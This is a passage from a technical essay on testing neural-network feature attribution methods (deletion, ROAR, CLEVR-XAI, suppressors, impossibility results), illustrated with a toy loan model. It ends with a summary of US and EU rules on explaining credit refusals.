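| Shapley value | (2, 2.5, 0.5) | 0.17 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (2, 2.67, 0.33) | 0.19 | 0 |
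| Gradient times difference | (2, 4, 1) | 0.33 | 4 |

The separate falls score best on the first test by definition, and any method that conserves the difference scores perfectly on the second. A lender could therefore make either kind of explanation look best by choosing the test.

### Cases that the network never saw

The main flaw in all these tests is that replacing inputs can produce a case unlike anything in the training data. Setting the declined applicant's credit history to zero gives (2, 1, 0), someone who has missed a payment without ever having had credit. The network still returns a score of 3, but nothing in its training gives us reason to expect that score to be right. Wang and colleagues point out that when the score falls after an input is removed, the cause may be the lost information or noise added by the removal, and the two are hard to separate.

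The simplest remedy is to use more plausible replacements. A lender can take values from several real applicants and replace related inputs together, so that the result describes a possible applicant. For images, analysts often use blurred pixels instead of black ones. They can also choose values that usually occur with the remaining inputs, but these may partly restore the information the test was supposed to remove.

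Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a more thorough remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by their contributions.
2. Replace a chosen fraction of the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value, such as the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after the removal of random pixels.

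The new network has seen altered images in training, so a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a deliberately wrong ranking, which put the useless inputs first. Accuracy fell anyway without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the network, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only informative ones were left to remove. The procedure takes a lot of computation, partly because they trained five networks for each method and each fraction removed.

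However, ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not the one that made the decision. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a network uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ carries the same information. A correct explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$. But after $x_1$ is removed, the new network learns to use $x_2$ and accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the test.

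Deletion without retraining also works poorly when inputs are duplicated, because of the same saturation problem that makes occlusion fail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR, too, may show no fall in accuracy until every redundant input has been removed.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. In a test on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until the 70% of pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had been removed. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth heatmaps, was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping it, so they blurred the heatmaps from their own method, which then scored about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry explanations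 in both ROAR and ROAD, a cheaper test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. This is probably because following a smooth heatmap removes whole regions, while following a scattered one leaves similar pixels next to every gap.

### Objects that a question picks out

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to leave the input unchanged and use a task where the right explanation is known. Arras and colleagues built such a test, CLEVR-XAI, from 10,000 computer-generated pictures. Each shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a network has to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background carries no information, so the contributions should fall mainly on the sphere.

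The test has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 harder ones that can involve several. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured what share of the total contribution lay on the target object:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

They also calculated a rank accuracy. If the object covers $K$ pixels, this is the fraction of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie on it. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

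| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
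| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The ranking conflicts with several earlier ones. Grad-CAM comes last here, although it passed the randomization tests and did well under ROAR, while guided backpropagation does fairly well despite failing the randomization tests. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap is part of the problem, since its rank accuracy rises to 0.55 for large objects.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on this same benchmark, so the scores reflect each method at its best. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference but 0.27 with black. Samek also helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, the highest-scoring method, though the right answers come from the pictures and not from anyone's judgment.

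The best-performing version used the positive-only rule, whose explanations hardly depend on a network's later layers, in every hidden layer. Arras and colleagues saw no harm from this in their 12-layer network. The two findings are compatible because a new question changes the network's hidden values, which do affect the rule's explanations. Sixt and colleagues had kept the picture and its hidden values fixed and changed only which output they explained.

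For a lender, the more serious limitation is that the benchmark turns every heatmap into positive numbers before scoring it, so it cannot penalise a rule for not showing that a long credit history helped the applicant.

Another objection is that the network may not need to look at the target object, since it could, for example, recognise the object's shape from its shadow. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by looking at the object itself. The results for the best methods hardly changed, and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.87.

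### Planted features

Zhou and colleagues modified real photographs so that they would know which features a network had to use. They collected pictures of bird species that are easy to confuse and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict the labels. Then they altered every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blurring part of it, adding noise, or changing its brightness or hue. A network could score well only by detecting the alteration.

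They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate on new pictures. For these, nearly all the contribution should lie in the set $F$ of pixels that the alteration can affect. With $s_i$ as the contribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ as the number of pixels, they calculated

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

SHAP, a sampling method based on Shapley values, did best of the five methods tested. It put 69% of the contribution in the right region on average, but that region covered 40% of the picture, so a random map would have put about 40% there. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when its absence was the reason for the decision. SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people need the most help with faint ones.

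Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than they would have received if attention were spread evenly over the words.

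These results are poor, but the picture tests did not include DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. They covered the gradient, a smoothed gradient, Grad-CAM and two sampling methods.

Reassigning the labels matters because a network may not use a planted feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared explanations across pairs of models and inputs with known differences in importance. Zhou and colleagues counter that a network can ignore either the object or the background when both predict the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this doubt by using a fully synthetic setting, but acknowledges that the setting may look primitive compared with real data.

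Even when the correct answers are known, an explanation method's results need a baseline for comparison. In their simulated-gene study, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also explained networks with random weights to see how much of the agreement with the known links came from the network's design rather than its training.

### How often methods disagree

Most lenders have no known correct attributions for their own data, so they may compare several methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. They paid little attention to the sizes of the attributions,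 which they did not consider comparable across methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between the top $k$ features of two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. The researchers applied the measures to all 15 pairs of six methods.

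On a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. Feature agreement was higher, but it cannot fall below 0.6 when comparing the top five of seven features. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features. On news articles, they usually agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words.

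Part of this disagreement is harmless, because methods that measure sensitivity should give different results from methods that measure contribution. Across the defendant models, the two sensitivity methods (the gradient and its smoothed version) agreed with each other, as did the two contribution methods (gradient times input and integrated gradients), but the gradient disagreed with both contribution methods. The unit being scored also matters. On photographs, two sampling methods that scored whole regions had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and the smoothed gradient, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

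People's responses to the disagreement are more worrying. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants who chose one over the other often relied on a method's reputation or their own intuition. Fourteen of the 25 had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

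### When the tests disagree

Measuring faithfulness does not always settle the matter, because the measures can disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their example has four inputs that are either on or off. All four are on, the score is 20, and switching off one input at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two largest contributions in each as its stated reasons:

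| Explanation | Stated reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Inputs 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Inputs 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Inputs 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of changing any single input, but its two main inputs produce a score of only 1 when the others are off. Switching off input 3 or input 4 alone has little effect, but switching off both lowers the score by 19. The network behaves normally, since switching an input on never lowers its score.

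Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures test different claims. Infidelity tests whether contributions predict changes in the score, comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depends on the stated reasons, and sufficiency tests whether those reasons support the decision on their own. A list of contributions could be meant as any of these claims, so anyone choosing a test has to justify it by what readers are supposed to learn from the explanation. They apply this argument to credit notices, including the choice of reference.

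Two tests of the same claim can disagree because one of them uses impossible inputs, which is an error to fix. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the claim or only part of the measurement.

For the declined applicant, the right test depends on what the lender claims. If the lender says the application would have succeeded with the approved applicant's payment record, the test is to replace the missed payments with that record. The score becomes −1, an approval, so the claim is true. If the lender says the missed payments were enough for a refusal on their own, the test is to keep them and replace everything else. The score is again −1, so the claim is false. Keeping both the missed payments and the debt gives a score of 1, a refusal, so those two reasons together would have been enough.

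### Which tests to run, and what to report

A lender should decide what its explanation claims before it runs any test, and then start with the checks that can make the later ones pointless:

1. Check that the contributions add up to the score or difference being explained, including any share for the biases.
2. Run the randomization test.
3. Try the method on a network whose reasons are known. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before analysing the real model. A lender could train a network on invented applicants whose outcomes depend only on missed payments.
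4. Replace inputs in the real network, separately and in groups, with values from real applicants. With three inputs, all eight combinations are easy to run.
5. Compare the result with a second method that uses the same score and reference, and look for the cause of any difference before calling either one wrong.

ROAR is less useful here, because it can't test the explanation given to one applicant by the network that refused the loan.

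The report on these tests should name the score, the propagation rule and the reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds to this list the path between reference and input, the meaning of a missing feature and the choice of perturbations, if the method depends on them. The lender should also state how it replaced inputs, how a random order performed, and which tests failed. An average is not enough, because each applicant receives only one explanation. In CLEVR-XAI, integrated gradients had an average mass accuracy of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so many individual explanations were much worse than the average.

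## What contribution scores cannot establish

Contributions can pass all of these tests and still mislead people, because the tests only compare the contributions with the network. Even when the contributions are correct, a declined applicant may be wrong to assume that similar applicants get similar explanations, that an input with a large contribution is related to repayment, that contributions show how the score would respond to a change, or that they show what to do next.

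### Similar cases with different explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much small changes to an input alter the explanation. They took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. The classifier's labels stayed the same. But on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterward, whether importance was measured with the gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. People can also deliberately alter an explanation without changing the prediction.

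The random changes did less damage than this figure suggests. The overall shape of the heatmaps hardly changed, so much of the turnover must have come from pixels being replaced by others nearby. A reader would have identified the same important region both times, but not the same individual pixels. Smaller images were also less fragile, which fits the researchers' analysis that the problem grows with the number of inputs.

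A network with three inputs can still have the problem. If the declined applicant's credit history were close to 2 instead of 1, the second hidden unit would be about to switch off:

| Credit history | Score | Basic rule | Rescale, against the approved (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 1.01 | (4, 4, −1.99) | (2, 2.01, 0.00) |
| 2.01 | 1.00 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |

These two applicants are nearly identical, and their scores differ by 0.01. But under the basic rule, missed payments tie for the main reason in one case and come a distant second in the other. The Rescale rule doesn't produce this jump here.

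Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network, not the attribution method. The gradient does differ between the two inputs, and the method computes it correctly each time. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but a weaker one of the basic rule, which is supposed to divide up a score that has hardly changed.

Later research found the same fragility in more methods, with some exceptions. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) lists experiments in which small changes to the input greatly changed the explanations from SHAP and LIME. (LIME samples cases close to the one being explained and fits a simple model to the network's outputs.) It also cites a 2021 proof that the smoothed gradient and a variant of LIME are stable, meaning the explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change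 in the input. A stable method can still be inaccurate, since one that gave every applicant the same three numbers would be perfectly stable.

A lender can check whether recording errors could affect the order of the reasons by changing each input by a plausible error and recomputing the contributions. If the order changes, the lender should not present one reason as clearly the most important.

### Inputs that matter to the model but not to the outcome

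Suppose an instrument measures a signal of 1 plus noise of 3, so its reading is $a = 4$. A second instrument measures only the noise, so its reading is $b = 3$. The best model for predicting the signal is $a - b$, which gives 1. Gradient times input assigns 4 to $a$ and −3 to $b$. These contributions add up to the output and describe the calculation correctly. But $b$ alone is useless for predicting the signal, because the noise varies independently of the signal.

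An input like $b$, which improves a prediction without being related to the outcome, is called a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned about such inputs in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Brain researchers often want to know where a mental process takes place, but a model can give a large weight to a location that only helps to cancel noise.

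*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees a large contribution for sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

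Ignoring small contributions doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be large. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the weights for a case where both inputs are noisy but only $a$ contains the signal. In the best linear classifier,

$$\frac{w_b}{w_a} = -c\,\frac{s_a}{s_b}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs, and $c$ is the correlation between the two noises. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the input with no information about the outcome gets a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the input that has all of it.

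Deletion tests cannot detect the mistake either. Setting $b$ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4 and makes the prediction much worse, so a method that gives $b$ a large contribution looks faithful, but it is faithful only to the model.

To find out whether an input is related to the outcome, one has to look at the data. The 2014 paper's solution for linear models, called the activation pattern, is the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. In the example, the output is always equal to the signal, so

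$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,\, a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{signal}), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(b,\, a - b) = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{noise}, \text{signal}) = 0$$

The suppressor now gets zero, as it should. But these numbers no longer show how the model calculates its output, so they complement the contributions and cannot replace them.

The 2021 paper compared many methods on artificial pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, was in the upper left and upper right. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures each and trained linear classifiers on them. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right.

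In one test on images, layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition and LIME all assigned credit to the upper right corner, which contained nothing that distinguished the classes. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave that corner much more credit than the lower left, which contained only signal. The researchers scored each method by how well it separated pixels related to the class from the rest, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result would score 1. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, and the propagation methods did moderately well. The activation pattern and two methods that extend it to neural networks were nearly perfect.

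This ranking depends on the definition of a correct answer. Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class, so methods that measure this relation do best. They also acknowledge it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

### Whether the model really uses a suppressor

The model does use $b$, which is a reason to give $b$ a contribution. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for example when looking for errors. But they object that $a$ and $b$ don't vary independently, because they share the same noise. If the noise rises from 3 to 5, the readings become 6 and 5 and the contributions become 6 and −5, although the output is still 1 and nothing relevant has changed.

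Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and question what it means to say that such a model "uses" $b$, since its output is statistically independent of $b$. But if the second instrument broke and always read zero, the output in the example would jump to 4, which an engineer responsible for the system needs to know. The contribution of −3 therefore correctly describes the calculation, and it is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence about what predicts the signal.

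When a lender's model uses a protected attribute such as sex or race as an input, a contribution from that input may mean that the model treats a group as a worse risk. It may also mean that the model is correcting another input whose usual level differs between groups. Contribution scores cannot distinguish the two cases, so the lender has to compare repayment rates and the other inputs across the groups.

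### Correlated inputs

Even when every input is informative, correlations between inputs make contributions harder to interpret. Suppose a lender records debt in two ways that almost always agree. Two trained networks might predict equally well, even though one relies on the first record and the other on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such situations no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

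A faithful ranking puts the first record higher for one network and the second higher for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking does not allow ties, so no ranking can have all three properties. A lender that retrains its network every month could therefore give identical applicants different main reasons without any change in accuracy. It would be better to give up completeness and report the two records as a single reason.

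*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that contributions from single inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups instead. In the two-instrument example, the group of $a$ and $b$ contributes 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the signal, so readers don't have to interpret the −3 separately.

Correlations also make Shapley values depend more on how the analyst treats missing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that filling in missing inputs without regard to the known ones generally gives the same result as choosing values that fit the known ones only when the inputs are independent. Suppose the signal and the noise both average zero, and the noise varies so widely that $a$ alone reveals almost nothing about the signal. If the analyst sets missing inputs to their averages, the contributions are again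 4 and −3. If the analyst instead averages over values that fit the known reading, the two readings share the output equally, at about 0.5 each, because neither is informative without the other. The contribution of $b$ changes sign but is still not zero.

### Predicting what the model would do

A positive contribution does not establish that more of that input would raise the score, and a contribution of zero does not establish that the input makes no difference. In the loan network, the declined applicant's missed payments contribute zero when the reference case is the approved applicant (1, 1, 2), but the lender would have approved the loan if the declined applicant had missed no payments.

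*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average reference output. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

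Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one input varies within some interval around its present value. For example, the score might rise with debt or fall with it. The user sees the contributions but not the model. Let the specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the model where the user does worst. Then

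$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the contributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two conditions must hold. The reference cases must include input values outside the interval, and the models that the user considers possible must include ones that show either behaviour inside the interval and follow simple, piecewise linear shapes outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

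The proof works because a contribution depends on the reference case, which can be far from the values the user cares about. For example, debt is the only input to three imaginary models. The applicant has two units of debt, the reference case has one, and the user asks what happens between 1.5 and 2.5 units.

| Model | Score at the reference, debt 1 | Score at debt 2 | Between 1.5 and 2.5 | Contribution of debt |
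|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | Rises with debt | 5 |
| B | −3 | 2 | Falls with debt | 5 |
| C | 7 | 2 | Rises with debt | −5 |

Since debt is the only input, its contribution is the whole difference between the two scores. Model B has the same contribution as A but responds to debt in the opposite way. Model C responds as A does but has the opposite contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour inside the interval and any contribution, some model has both, so the contribution doesn't rule out any behaviour. DeepLIFT's contributions would be just as misleading for these three models, because they also add up to the difference.

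The theorem concerns methods that satisfy their requirements, and shows that satisfying them does not make the contributions informative about how the network behaves on nearby inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly describes it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

The result from Bilodeau and colleagues describes the worst case, so contributions may still be informative about the networks people actually train. They are informative when the model is known to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at less extreme cases. For a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the contribution did not match the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

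They also trained neural networks on eight real datasets: five tables, including one of decisions on credit applications, and three image collections. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases, then checked whether the contributions showed which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs had a strong effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, the smoothed gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. Evidently, the theorem can't be ignored for trained networks.

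The gradient has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on a reference case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a sufficiently small change matters, and that no complete and linear method can guarantee this. For larger changes, the gradient can also fail.

The most reliable solution is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a user wants to detect whether changing one input within a range of size $\delta$ can have an effect of at least $\varepsilon$, and the model's output never changes faster than $L$ times the input. By testing $n$ random values, the user can detect such an effect with a probability of at least

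$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and without false alarms. If the fraction is 0.1, for example, 22 runs are enough for a probability of 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000. That is no obstacle for a small loan model, and a lender with a specific question, such as what would happen with one unit less debt, needs only one run.

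### Advice on how to change the decision

Contributions are not designed to provide recourse, which is a change that a person can make and that leads to a better decision. When the declined applicant is compared with the approved applicant (1, 0, 2), missed payments have the largest contribution, but the declined applicant cannot undo a missed payment. Reducing the debt to just under one unit would be enough for approval. If the applicant first waited until the credit history reached two units, reducing the debt to just under 1.5 units would be enough.

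Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet both of two requirements. First, the scores must always point in a direction where moving some distance, within the person's reach, improves the outcome enough. Second, the method must be continuous, so that the explanation never jumps between nearly identical people. Such a model exists for any reasonable definition of a good enough outcome that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.

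An explanation that varies continuously with the input cannot always show which way to change that input. Take the function $x^2$, and suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Anyone above 0.75 has to increase $x$, anyone below −0.75 has to decrease it, and anyone in between can do either. A helpful explanation is therefore positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75, so if it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, even though both directions work.

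Even with an ordinary model, contribution scores can fail to show which change to the input would change the decision. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model's score is the square of the difference in average brightness. For one rejected photo, darkening the background would have helped, but integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and the smoothed gradient all gave every pixel the same value. Changing every pixel by the same amount would have left the model's score unchanged.

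If an explanation cannot provide both recourse and stability, Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority. This seems right for someone who needs a loan, and it means an explanation that changes abruptly is not always defective. They also suggest listing several options instead of one, which would let the user of the photo website see that either a darker or a lighter background might work.

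The loan network avoids the conflict because its approved applicants form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two approved applicants would also be approved. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for such models, the direction to the nearest acceptable case is both helpful and continuous, as long as any input can change. But the nearest case for the declined applicant would involve a fraction of a missed payment, so the lender would do better to search directly among possible changes.

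### Changing the score and changing the risk

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes an attribution from a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed an input. In real life, changing one input often changes others, so advice that is correct for the model may fail in practice. Suppose the declined applicant reduces the debt from 2 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the score falls to −0.2 and the lender approves the loan. But if the applicant reduces the debt by closing the oldest account, and the credit history drops from 1 to 0 as a result, the score is 0.8 and the lender declines again.

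To predict such side effects, the lender would have to know how the inputs affect one another. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recourse generally requires perfect knowledge of these causal relationships, which observational data alone cannot provide. Partial knowledge can still help. For example, a lender may well know how closing an account affects the recorded history.

A lower risk score also doesn't mean that the applicant has become more likely to repay. Moving a debt to a relative's name would reduce the applicant's recorded debt without improving the family's finances. Haufe and colleagues make the same point with a medical example, in which treating a symptom may change a model's diagnosis but doesn't cure the disease that causes it. A lender can tell applicants what would have changed its decision, but it needs separate evidence before claiming that the same steps would make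 them more likely to repay.

### Using a simpler model instead

These problems raise the question of whether lenders should use networks that need explaining at all. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should instead use models people can understand directly, such as short decision trees or linear models with few inputs. As Fokkema and colleagues summarise the objection, explanations of a finished model are often unfaithful or not detailed enough.

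Haufe and colleagues answer that simple models have the same limitations. The model $a - b$, for example, gives a suppressor as much weight as the informative input. Using fewer inputs makes a model easier to examine but does not guarantee that the remaining inputs are related to the outcome. They conclude that nobody can fully interpret even a simple model without knowing how its data were generated.

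This answer is correct about suppressors and causes, but it leaves much of Rudin's case unrefuted. A linear model's gradient is the same for every applicant, so it does not jump when the input changes slightly. Its weights show exactly how the score would respond to any change, which is why the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues excludes linear models. A linear model also allows advice on recourse that varies continuously with the input. A simple model therefore removes the difficulties caused by the network, but not those caused by the data.

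A linear formula may be less accurate than the network, and a lender can measure the difference. Near the declined applicant (2, 1, 1), the loan network reduces to $2x_1 + 4x_2 - x_3 - 5$. Used for everyone, this formula would make the same decision as the network for that applicant, for both approved applicants, and for the declined applicants with three missed payments and with four units of debt. But it would approve someone with two units of debt, one missed payment and four units of history, whom the network declines (the formula gives −1 and the network gives 1). Before choosing the network, the lender should check its records to see whether applicants like this one repaid their loans. If most of them did, the network is harder to explain and also wrong about them.

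## Giving a declined loan applicant the reasons

A lender that keeps its network still has to tell the declined applicant (2, 1, 1) why it refused the loan. In the United States it must give the main reasons, and contributions suit this because they rank the inputs. In the European Union it must explain how it used the applicant's data, which also requires running the network again with different inputs.

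### What US law asks for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons or disclose that the applicant may ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, allows 30 days from a complete application. The duty dates from 1976 and, according to Shanklin and colleagues, has two purposes. It discourages discrimination, because lenders know they must explain a refusal, and it helps applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

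The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of Regulation B, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. There is no required number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

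The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either from applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing total or from all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

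Both comparisons assume a scorecard, in which every factor earns its own points. The loan network has no separate points for missed payments, since their effect depends on the debt and the credit history. Contributions are the natural substitute, because on an additive model they reproduce the CFPB's comparison exactly. If a lender averages the contributions over $n$ reference applicants $r$, the contribution of factor $i$ is

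$$C_i = f_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r} f_i(r_i)$$

This is the gap between the applicant's points on that factor and the reference group's average. Different attribution methods give different results for a neural network, and the commentary has no test for deciding which are similar enough.

A lender can explain some refusals without calculating contributions. If it automatically declines anyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

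### Withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders' duty to give specific reasons applied in full even when complex algorithms prevented them from identifying those reasons accurately. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

Lenders that use neural networks must still give declined applicants reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB explained that guidance is generally non-binding, that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it might reissue some of the withdrawn documents. The CFPB also announced that it was cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require, although other federal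 agencies and the states can still take enforcement action.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule changing Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements in place, as well as the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. According to the summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule concerns disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral, and under the new rule the Act no longer covers it. The National Consumer Law Center, a critic of the rule, lists the same three changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

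### What EU law asks for

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. Another court asked what the company had to do in practice to comply.

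On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, so a lender cannot comply by sending the applicant the network's weights.

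A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

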